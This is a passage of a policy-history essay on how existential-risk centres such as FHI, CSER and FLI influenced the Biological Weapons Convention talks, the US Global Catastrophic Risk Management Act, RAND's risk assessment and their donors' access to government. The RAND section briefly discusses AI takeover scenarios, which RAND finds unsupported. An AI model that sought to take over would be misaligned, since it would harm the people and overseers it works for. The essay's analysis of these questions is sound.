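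This was one of 17 such events that week, a record according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019), and France held another at the same time. People from 37 NGOs and academic institutions also attended the meeting (UN Geneva, 2017), so delegates could easily have left without hearing from either centre.

Millett was one of seven drafters of the NGOs' joint statement, which listed him under his consultancy, Biosecure, rather than FHI. Rhodes and Sundaram were among the 40 individuals who endorsed it. In the statement, the NGOs made more specific requests, for a working group on science that could recommend action, a scientific officer in the support unit, and a staff of five. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, had proposed working groups a month earlier.

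Later that week members agreed a programme for 2018 to 2020, with two days a year for science and technology. But they kept the old format, in which experts meet and write factual reports for the annual meeting. The NGOs got the regular discussion of science that they and the depositaries had wanted, but not the stronger working group.

After 2017 the two centres were less visible at the official meetings. CSER endorsed another joint statement, NTI's *Joint NGO statement* (2018), but neither centre hosted any of the events that UNODA lists for the August 2018 expert meetings or for that December. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American university centre, hosted three. At a later meeting, according to CSER's *Side Event*, Sundaram gave an introduction to extreme biological risks at a lunch session hosted by the Simon Institute.

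FHI also held a more private meeting with Johns Hopkins and NTI at Wilton Park in November 2018, for 42 senior policymakers and experts. Wilton Park's *Powerful actor, high impact bio-threats* (2019) describes the meeting. These events are good evidence that the researchers were heard, which is the first of the five steps, but not that they achieved any of the later steps.

### What is it worth paying to prevent extinction?

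The argument Snyder-Beattie presented in Geneva had appeared in a journal that August. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) asked whether governments should spend money guarding against a biological catastrophe that would probably never happen. They divided a programme's cost by the number of years of life it could be expected to save.

They used a World Bank estimate of the cost of bringing every country's human and animal health services up to a minimum international standard, which they put at about $250 billion for a century of protection. They assumed that better health services would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because an attacker capable of causing extinction would probably have planned for the better services.

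To estimate the benefit, they assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. Extinction would then destroy about 10^16 years of life. If the chance of extinction from biological weapons this century is 2%, cutting it by a hundredth, to 1.98%, would save an expected two trillion years of life, at a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life.

Nobody knows the real chance, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated it in three ways. They also repeated the calculation with a discount rate:

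| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life, no discounting | Cost per year of life, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 Oxford conference | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Risk assessments of laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Death tolls in past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

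The same programme would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million per year of life saved if its only benefit were to limit attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people. Without discounting, preventing extinction looks at least a hundred times better value, even on the lowest estimate of the risk.

Most of this advantage comes from people who do not yet exist. With a 5% discount rate, only the survey-based estimate falls below $100,000 per year of life, roughly what rich countries consider reasonable to spend on health care. That estimate is also the least reliable, because it uses the same conference survey as the 2014 brief on technological risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie admitted that the survey was subjective and one number in the laboratory estimate was "somewhat arbitrary". They thought the results were useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

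They nevertheless concluded that a government with a short time horizon should prioritise the worst cases over small attacks. Most of their figures support this, but the $16 million at the top of the laboratory range is worse than even their undiscounted figure for attacks that kill tens of thousands, so the conclusion depends on which estimate one believes.

The calculation also has little bearing on the treaty, because the $250 billion would go to human and animal health services, not to the BWC. Millett and Snyder-Beattie discussed the treaty's budget only in their conclusions. They contrasted it with that of the chemical weapons organisation and pointed out that many more staff would still cost far less than better health services. They did not estimate how much a larger support unit would reduce the risk.

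Toby Ord of FHI later made the contrast more memorable by comparing the treaty's budget with that of a McDonald's restaurant. His comparison shows how little governments spend on the treaty, but not what more money would achieve. The comparison with the chemical weapons organisation's budget is more informative, though still not quite fair, because much of that budget pays for inspections that BWC members have never agreed to.

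Members added one post to the support unit at their 2022 review conference, which left the unit with fewer than the five posts that the NGOs had called a baseline in 2017. The NGOs had been asking for more staff for years, so the new post is weak evidence that either budget comparison changed anyone's mind.

### The two horizon scans

The survey that Sundaram presented in Geneva was a horizon scan. CSER led it, and Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, describe how 27 experts from Britain and the United States reduced a long list to twenty:

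1. Each expert submitted two to five issues that might affect society worldwide. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70.
2. The experts scored every issue anonymously from 1 to 1,000 for plausibility, novelty and likely impact, and recorded whether they had heard of it before.
3. The organisers adjusted for generous and harsh markers and drew up a shortlist of 34.
4. Two or three people, usually not specialists in the subject, investigated each issue on the shortlist.
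5. The group discussed the issues at a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, then scored them again in private. With a few adjustments, the top 20 became the final list.

The third step adjusts each score by measuring it against the same person's other scores. Suppose one expert's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 300 with a standard deviation of 200. A score of 700 is two standard deviations above average for both, so it counts equally. Private scoring also lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous professor without doing so in public.

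The final list was much broader than the treaty. It included biological crime and military funding for biological engineering, but also better crops, replacement organs and new fuels. This made it more useful to a research council than to a diplomat choosing items for a two-day agenda.

For the second scan, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) worked with 38 people from 13 countries, including Nelson, Millett, Rhodes and Sundaram. They cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. Only a few of the 2017 issues reappeared, which they attributed to changes in research, a wider definition of the field and the new participants, who made up half the group. The lists therefore depended partly on who took part, and Kemp and colleagues acknowledged that most participants came from rich countries and too few were policymakers.

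One of the 2017 issues was vaccine methods that scientists could quickly adapt to a new disease. The first group had expected these to matter most after more than ten years, but by May 2020 many of the Covid-19 vaccines in development used them. The group had picked an important subject but badly misjudged the timing. Such a result is still useful to officials deciding what to watch, but less so to those deciding what to fund first.

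The scans had little visible influence on the treaty's meetings. At the 2019 expert meeting on science, delegates discussed genome editing and gene drives, both on the 2017 list. But both were already well known, and members had chosen genome editing as a topic for 2018 soon after the first scan appeared. The chair's account of the 2019 discussion, in the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019), does not credit the scan. The chair invited three independent experts, from Johns Hopkins, the US National Academies and the Wilson Center (a research institute in Washington), but none from FHI or CSER.

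The same account does use the phrase "global catastrophic biological risks", which is close to the title of the two centres' 2017 event. But the phrase more likely came from Johns Hopkins. Nancy Connell, who worked there, had spoken on that agenda item, and her centre had published a working definition of the phrase in 2017. The phrase had little official weight, because the meeting noted that the chair's paper "had no status".

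### The working group and the science body

The ninth review conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the *Joint NGO Statement* (2022), 17 organisations and 87 experts warned that biological weapons were becoming technically easier to develop. Members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with seven topics that included science, international cooperation and sharing information to build confidence, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group may propose "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said that it had ended a deadlock of 21 years, which means the deadlock began when the United States rejected the protocol.

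The working group has concentrated on two new bodies. One would review scientific developments and advise members on them. The other would help countries share equipment, knowledge and training for peaceful purposes, as Article X of the treaty requires. Many developing countries care at least as much about the second as the first, so negotiators have had to balance the two.

The science body is the closest to what the researchers wanted, but they did not originate the idea. Members had been submitting papers on scientific review since 2011, according to the 2019 UN report, which found "broad support" for a structured process. The NGOs wrote in 2017 that members had almost agreed on an annual review before the failed conference of 2016. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes a trial meeting of such a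 body, held in Trieste in February 2024 by scientists from all five UN regions. The partnership is a network of about 150 national academies, so it has more standing with most governments than two British university centres could have. Millett contributed to the NGOs' work, but the centres' counterfactual score for the proposal should probably be 5% at most.

Nelson was still advising members in December 2025, after FHI had closed. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2025), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, she urged them to create the science body and make AI in biology its first theme. Otherwise, she warned, they might spend another year deciding what it should look at, while new AI models appeared every few weeks. She also had three requests that went beyond the science body:

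- a trial in which AI would search public information and trade data for signs of a simulated violation;
- recognition of access to computing power as a form of assistance under Article X;
- codes of conduct for AI developers as well as laboratory scientists.

The second request is politically clever because it offers developing countries something they want while letting the provider keep control of sensitive models. The trial would be easier to arrange than a practice inspection, since no country would have to open a laboratory. But it would not settle what members should do when the evidence points to a real violation, a question that has divided them for decades. The academies had chosen AI as the subject of their own trial almost two years earlier, so Nelson could claim only part of the credit if the new body started with AI.

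Progress has been slow. According to CBW Events, the Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, circulated a draft text in 2025 but handled the two bodies separately. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports "modest progress" on the final day of the February 2026 session, and members adopted a procedural report.

In August members came much closer to agreement. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), by the analyst Richard Guthrie, reports that they had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. They settled most of the remaining wording on what future talks about verification might cover, and several paragraphs on the science body. Iran and the United States asked for more time to consider a text on sharing information, and members agreed on an updated version that afternoon. But they had not settled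 all the wording on trade restrictions, and talks on a trust fund for cooperation were to continue.

These disputes are about which exports a government may refuse, who will pay for cooperation, and how much members should reveal to each other, not whether a biological catastrophe is possible. A better estimate of extinction risk would not help Iran and the United States decide whether to trust each other's declarations. Haas's theory also helps explain why the centres had so little effect here, since governments had spent decades arguing about this treaty and forming firm views on it before FHI opened.

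The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was scheduled to last five days in the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). In a video message, Guterres told delegates that the treaty had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that biological weapons could cause "a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). That phrase is almost a definition of existential risk, so the researchers' main concern had reached the head of the UN, although the science body was still a draft.

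Bencini had warned in August that the process risked "imploding" if members did not agree in December. The next review conference is due in 2027, but Guthrie doubts that many governments would then pay for four more years of talks. He has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators there would not have to balance scientific advice against cooperation.

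## Did the idea of existential risk reach United States law?

Since December 2022, US law has included a definition of existential risk. It comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed as a small part of that year's defence authorisation act. The Act also requires officials to assess such risks, plan for them and rehearse the plan. They have published an assessment, but there is no public evidence of the plan or the rehearsal.

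### What the Act requires

The U.S. Code limits existential risk to outcomes in which humanity dies out. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The researchers' definition of existential risk is broader because it includes a permanent collapse that some people survive, which the Act would class only as a global catastrophe.

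A third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is much looser. It covers threats that might destroy critical infrastructure, so a cyberattack on the American power grid could qualify even if it affected no other country. The Act gives as examples pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from "emerging technologies", but it does not name AI.

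The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) have to do most of the work:

| Duty | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks with other departments and report to Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | Public assessment in October 2024 |
| Add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe to each federal emergency plan | None | No published strategy |
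| Lead an exercise to test the strategy | One year after adding it | No sign of one |
| Report to Congress on the exercise | One year after the exercise | Not due until FEMA holds one |

The strategy's planners must assume that a disaster has knocked out several kinds of infrastructure, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces cannot do much to help. A plan that worked in these conditions would be useful in many different disasters. CSER recommended this kind of general preparation to the House of Lords.

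However, the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the strategy, and the deadlines for the exercise and the final report depend on it. FEMA can therefore postpone all three indefinitely without missing a deadline. The Act also provides no money, and it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

### Who promoted it

Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. They were the two most senior members of the Senate's homeland security committee, which approved it by voice vote in August, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). John Cornyn, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, joined as sponsors that month. Michael McCaul introduced a version in the House of Representatives, but it stalled after being referred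 to a subcommittee, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*.

By October the bill had become one section of a much larger package, printed in the Congressional Record (2022). Congress passes a defence act every year, so members often try to attach smaller bills to it. This probably explains how a bill about human extinction became law within six months.

The original bill was stronger. It would have required the president to set up a committee of senior officials within 90 days, and to report on whether the government could keep working after each kind of disaster. The final Act left out both requirements, along with a duty to make the strategy public. It also dropped the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve from the list of participants.

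The sponsors presented the bill as ordinary preparedness. They wanted the government to be ready for "high-consequence events, regardless of their low probability", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (*Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*). When Peters introduced the bill, the committee warned that people might abuse AI in ways that posed a catastrophic risk (*Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*). The Act also covers accidents with new technology, which is closer to the centres' concern about losing control of AI.

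There is very little evidence that any of the centres promoted the bill. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, supported it in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, but the Federation is not an existential-risk centre. Nothing published shows that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), FHI or FLI drafted the bill or advised its sponsors. GCRI's Tony Barrett went to work for an agency of the Department of Homeland Security, which the Act put in charge, but there is no sign that he was involved with the Act.

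The committee's report on the bill cites only two sources. One is a 2021 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity that had published its 2016 report jointly with the Global Priorities Project. The other is *Global Trends 2040*, a 2021 forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the US intelligence agencies and had already discussed existential risk. The centres' ideas may have reached the senators through either document.

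The sponsors also had their own reasons for the bill. Covid-19 had killed a million Americans by the time they introduced it, and Portman had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. The best evidence of the researchers' influence is the distinction between global catastrophic and existential risk, which comes from their field. But scoring their counterfactual influence on the Act itself would be almost entirely guesswork until somebody explains who drafted it.

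### The RAND assessment

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND, a large American policy institute, runs for the department. RAND announced the result in its newsletter on 31 October 2024 (*Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*), ten months after the report to Congress was due.

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered the Act's six examples, taking AI and synthetic biology as the emerging technologies. They searched research databases for unclassified studies. For each danger, they asked how it could arise, what harm it could do, how good the evidence was, and what anyone could do about it. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's own life. A disaster that destroyed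 most governments could therefore count as a catastrophe even if it killed relatively few people.

| Danger | Likelihood | Expected change in the risk over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One super-eruption in about 15,000 years | None | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on global effects |
| Asteroid or comet | One impact with global effects in about 10 million years | None, or a decrease | Geological record and telescope observations |
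| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Increase | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Increase | Good for temperatures in the near term |
| Pandemic | No overall figure | Increase | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Increase of unknown size | Very little |

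Willis and colleagues did not make probabilities central to the assessment because they thought the evidence was too thin for several of the six dangers, and that a single scale would hide how much the dangers differed. The estimate that a super-eruption has about a 0.2% chance of happening in 30 years comes from the geological record, whereas any similar figure for AI would come from asking people's opinions.

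This caution is reasonable, but it left part of the request unanswered. Congress had asked for estimates of each threat "where reasonably feasible and credible". It had also asked, without that condition, for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues did not include the second request among their tasks. Officials with a limited budget still have to compare the six dangers, and without agreed estimates they will probably rely on their own unstated ones.

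The assessment was less alarming about extinction than some of the centres' work. Willis and colleagues judged that a nuclear war fought with existing or foreseeable arsenals was unlikely to kill everyone. Pielke stressed that they did not call climate change an existential risk, although US defence secretary Lloyd Austin had.

They were most sceptical about AI. They expected it mainly to make other dangers worse, for example by giving terrorists technical information or sending generals false warnings of attack. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over within 30 years, and described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". But they also found very little evidence of any kind about how likely an AI catastrophe was, so the lack of evidence for a takeover is not very reassuring.

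RAND's emphasis has since changed. In September 2026 it published a paper on American strategy for superintelligence, which it introduced by saying that "a growing number of experts" thought such systems possible (*The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*). The next assessment is not due until December 2033, so the government will be relying on a 2024 judgment about AI for another seven years unless officials update it sooner.

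### How RAND used the centres' research

Willis and colleagues relied on the centres' work most when defining their subject. They started from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and noted that some people credit him with founding the field. They also cited Ord's book *The Precipice*. Because the Act mentioned only extinction, they used this literature to explain why a permanent collapse might matter too. They took their definition of civilisational collapse from Haydn Belfield of CSER, and cited work by Seth Baum of GCRI and others on what might happen to survivors.

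The centres' figures had less influence. FHI had surveyed people at a 2008 Oxford conference, and its researchers used the results in their 2014 brief and again for their biosecurity calculations. Willis and colleagues listed the survey among many estimates of nuclear risk but did not adopt any of them.

They also set out the ethical argument that existential risk should have priority because of the number of people who may live in the future. They then gave objections, such as the political scientist Joseph Nye's warning against a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". They looked for measures that people on both sides could support, without taking a side themselves.

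The official assessment lists a pause in training more powerful systems as one way of managing AI risk, citing FLI's 2023 letter as the source. The pause is in the assessment's table of options but not among its five main recommendations, which concern risk assessment, research, planning, international cooperation and strategies that can cope with uncertainty, and no agency had agreed to it.

Willis and colleagues thanked Jason Matheny, RAND's president, among others, for advice, and cited his paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. Matheny had worked at FHI earlier in his career. This is a closer link than any known connection between the centres and the bill, but the report did not take the centres' side, as the chapter on AI shows.

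### What agencies have done since

The assessment is the only main product of the Act that is public. The duty to write the strategy was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*. Officials may have done some work in private, since the final Act does not require them to publish it.

FEMA has also lost capacity. Grawert and Abazajian (2026), who are critics of the administration, argue in *Administration’s Arbitrary, Unlawful Cuts to FEMA Funding and Staff Threaten American Communities* that cancelled grants and staff cuts have limited its ability to respond to disasters. Their argument is about ordinary disasters such as storms and floods, but an agency that is short of staff for those is unlikely to give much time to a strategy with no deadline. The US Agency for International Development, which the Act lists as a participant, closed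 in 2025.

In Britain, ministers and officials changed the national risk assessment, published a new biosecurity strategy and created the AI Safety Institute without a law that defined existential risk. A later government could reverse these decisions without a vote in Parliament. In the United States, only Congress can repeal the Act's definitions and duties, and they have survived a change of president.

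So far, though, the British approach has produced more. The renamed AI Security Institute has its own budget and technical staff, whereas the American Act has produced one report. Money and ministers' interest mattered more than legal status. The Act's main advantage is that a congressional committee can ask FEMA why it has not done something the law requires. British MPs can question ministers about their promises, but usually can't point to a legal duty.

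### California and the Senate forums

In August 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing FLI's Asilomar AI Principles, which include planning for catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, introduced it. This was an unusually direct success for FLI because the resolution endorsed its text by name.

But the resolution only expressed the legislature's opinion. It did not create an agency, a budget or any duty for companies, so it reached the second of the five steps, a mention in an official text. Binding rules came in 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, after vetoing a stricter one in 2024. ChatGPT and the rapid progress of AI explain those bills much better than the 2018 resolution does, although the resolution may have made legislators more familiar with the subject.

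In autumn 2023, the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine private forums on AI. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, took part in the one on innovation on 24 October, alongside investors, company executives and civil rights advocates. FLI wanted binding safety standards for the most powerful systems. About 150 people spoke at the forums. Because the meetings were closed, the speakers' written statements are a better record of what they asked for than of how senators responded.

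Schumer and three other senators published their conclusions in May 2024. They proposed working up to at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. They also asked for a better definition of artificial general intelligence and an assessment of its risks, which was close to the centres' concerns. They did not propose a pause or a licensing system, and by late 2026 Congress had not passed general safety rules for the most advanced models.

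## Who paid for the advice, and did it crowd out other concerns?

Governments paid for very little of the advice the centres gave them. Finland's foreign ministry funded the 2017 report on diplomacy, but much of the other money came from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Critics say that these donors gained unusual access to governments, that the researchers' values are narrow, and that talk of extinction distracts officials from harms AI already causes.

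### The donors

FHI's largest known funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling $20.4 million. The largest, in July 2018, was part of an award of up to £13.4 million over three years for work on AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. Other grants supported doctoral students and early-career researchers. Most of this money paid for research, so it would be wrong to count it all as lobbying.

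A smaller grant led more directly to policy work. Open Philanthropy (2017) helped FHI hire Piers Millett, a former Biological Weapons Convention official, and by that December he was chairing an FHI event at the treaty's meeting in Geneva. According to Open Philanthropy, its staff member Nick Beckstead investigated the £13.4 million award. He had worked at FHI and co-written its 2014 brief on technological risks, so the funder was relying partly on the judgment of a former FHI colleague.

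Jaan Tallinn has given mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses applications and recommends grants to donors. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from him, and its records list him as a donor for most of the grants.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with $10 million from Elon Musk and later launched a $25 million AI safety programme with help from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin. Buterin's whole gift was much larger than the programme. Musk also gave money to FHI and sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

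| Recipient | Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | $20.4 million | Mostly 2017–2021 |
| FHI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $1 million | 2020–2021 |
| CSER | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $290,000 | 2019–2021 |
| FLI | Elon Musk | $10 million | FLI's early days |
| FLI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $640,000 | 2019–2020 |
| CLTR | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $5.7 million | 2021–2026 |
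| APPG for Future Generations | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $250,000 | To June 2022 |
| APPG for Future Generations | Effective Altruism Funds | Over $60,000 | To June 2022 |

The sums for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include joint projects but exclude pledges that depended on the recipient raising money elsewhere. The APPG's totals come from the EA Forum page *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. CSER and CLTR also had other income, so the table does not show their full budgets.

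FLI also became a donor. In the second half of 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it provided $769,000 for CLTR and $365,000 for The Future Society, which had joined FLI's campaign for rules on general-purpose AI in 2022. Tallinn had been supporting The Future Society since 2020. So when these organisations agreed, officials were hearing from groups that shared a funder, friends and former colleagues. But some of FLI's allies in Brussels, such as Access Now and European Digital Rights, do not appear in the fund's records.

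### Did the donors gain unusual access?

Tallinn is the clearest example. He helped fund at least seven organisations that advised governments or parliaments, including CSER and FLI, which he co-founded, and he sat on expert groups for the European Commission and the UN. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Musk founded the AI company xAI, so both men had a commercial interest in how governments regulated AI.

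Tallinn's money also reached institutions that governments treat as independent experts. In 2024 he gave $4 million to Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. In 2025 he gave $1 million to a technology centre at RAND. RAND had already written the American assessment of catastrophic risk, in which it was sceptical about an AI takeover, so the gift cannot explain that conclusion. Tallinn's $1 million for David Krueger's research group in 2021 went through a Cambridge charity, although some press reports about the UK's AI taskforce implied that all such money went to individuals.

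In Westminster, donors paid the staff who ran the APPG for Future Generations. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, told donors in *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* that new funds would help the group to "embed the inquiry's recommendations into political party manifestos" before the 2024 election. Campaigning charities of all kinds try to do this, even if it sounds like buying influence. The group did not publish the inquiry, and its registration lapsed a few months before the election.

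The fund's records describe nearly all the grants to CLTR, CSER, FLI and the APPG as "general support", which leaves the recipient to decide what to recommend. But a donor can still influence a field by choosing which organisations survive, and an organisation whose income varies widely has a reason not to annoy its donors. CLTR, for example, received $1.9 million through the fund in 2021 but about $430,000 in 2026, plus up to $650,000 if it raised money elsewhere.

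The evidence that donors gained access is stronger than the evidence that they got what they wanted. Tallinn signed the EU's ethics guidelines even though they reduced long-term risk to a footnote, and he belonged to the UN body that chose to focus on near-term risks. Britain did not introduce licences for advanced AI, and no government adopted the pause FLI proposed.

Much of the funding was public. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their grant amounts, and the APPG named its funders in its own reports. Parliament's rules also require such groups to register outside benefits worth more than £1,500 a year. The EU's expert group disclosed less useful information, listing Tallinn under an investment company rather than under CSER or FLI. There is no sign that he hid these connections, which were easy to find. But an official who heard from CSER one week and CLTR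 the next would have had to search grant databases to discover that Tallinn supported both. Committees and ministries could solve most of this problem by asking every adviser to name their main funders.

Defenders of the centres can reasonably reply that anyone can inspect published advice, such as CSER's evidence to the Lords or FLI's proposed amendments, and compare it with the final texts. This defence does not cover private briefings or the memos that GovAI wrote for British officials.

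They can also point out that AI companies have far more resources. In Brussels, companies and trade associations had most of the recorded meetings on AI with lawmakers and senior officials in 2023. Without the donors, lawmakers would have heard even less from anyone asking for strict rules on the most powerful models. This reply is weaker for subjects that companies mostly ignore. Few of them lobby about how a national risk assessment is done, so a small grant can have a large influence there.

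### Are the researchers' values too narrow?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this criticism from inside the field, since she worked at FHI and he worked at CSER. They called the field's original and most influential school of thought the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism:** people should explore ways of becoming something more than human, such as digital minds or beings with much longer lives.
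- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding more happy people makes the world better.
- **Strong longtermism:** in at least some important decisions, the effects on the very distant future should matter most.

Together these beliefs imply that the future is enormously valuable. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation could run 10^58 happy simulated lives. If that is possible, even slightly reducing the risk of losing such a future could seem more important than saving millions of people today.

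The beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", which roughly means the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that this definition puts a nuclear war that killed everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Most people would probably find this grouping strange.

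Their evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is suggestive but incomplete. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Neither survey covered existential-risk researchers, and someone can reject utilitarianism and still think that extinction would be terrible. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, which is more direct evidence.

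Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against catastrophe will do great harm. For example, governments might use the threat of extinction to justify extreme powers. The 2014 brief from FHI and its partners included a proposal to register everyone who works in the most dangerous fields of research. Such a register might be a reasonable precaution in a democracy, but it could help an authoritarian government control its scientists.

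How much these values matter for policy depends on the proposal. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's case for spending on biosecurity relied heavily on counting future people, and most of its advantage disappeared when they discounted future lives at 5% a year. By contrast, the experience of Covid-19 is reason enough to support better pandemic plans or an independent auditor of government preparations. The values probably have more effect on which dangers the centres study. A researcher who wants to protect a vast technological future may choose to study AI rather than extreme heat, which is likely to kill many people but unlikely to kill everyone.

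Governments did not adopt the techno-utopian definition either. American law limits existential risk to extinction, and the Lords committee preferred its own, much broader definition of extreme risk. Elected politicians could therefore use some of the researchers' proposals while rejecting their values. This only partly answers Cremer and Kemp, who also worry about who chooses which dangers politicians hear about. They recommend separating the study of extinction from theories about what makes the future valuable, recruiting people with different views, and letting a wider public deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

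Others in the field have accepted part of the criticism. Beard and Hobson reprinted the paper as the second chapter of their anthology. In their introduction, they describe the field's origins among transhumanists, its later reliance on effective altruism for money and staff, and its "arguably disproportionately" strong focus on dangers from technologies that many of its members want to develop. But Cremer and Kemp have said that they lost friends and collaborators over the paper, partly in arguments about whether donors might stop funding them and their institutions. Their account shows how dependence on a few funders can discourage criticism, though it does not prove that any donor would have withdrawn funding.

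### The case that extinction is a distraction

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, and called for discussion of actual risks. The most detailed recent version of this argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to how longtermists compare AI's long-term risks with present ones, though they do not deny that the long-term risks exist.

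Suppose an official can either cut the chance of extinction by one in a million or stop an algorithm from unfairly rejecting 100,000 job applicants. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, the first option saves a million lives on average, which no realistic number of unfair rejections could outweigh. The official could be wrong about the probability by a factor of a hundred and still get the same answer. Loi and colleagues argue that this calculation looks more precise than it is, because such probabilities are personal judgments, not observed frequencies. The calculation also has no good way to include rights, which many people think governments should respect even when violating them would do more good.

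Loi and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of concern cannot easily coexist while longtermists use this method, because one will always override the other. This is a strong objection to basing a budget on such a calculation alone. But no government in Britain, Europe or the United States is known to have set its AI budget this way, and RAND declined to make probabilities central to its assessment for the US government.

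They also argue that extinction suits AI companies as a subject because it does not threaten their near-term profits. That may be true of a company's vague statements about superintelligence. The argument fits FLI and GovAI less well, since a pause or a licensing system would have cost the companies a great deal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Talk of existential risk must first cause something, such as more hype and investment, which must then draw attention away from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, but accepts that executives who promote self-regulation could be a distraction.

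As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues describe a US Senate fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy. It placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the private forums on AI. The placement gave the funder's network access to an important office, but Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which better explains his role in the forums. The senators' conclusions also fell well short of the binding rules FLI had wanted.

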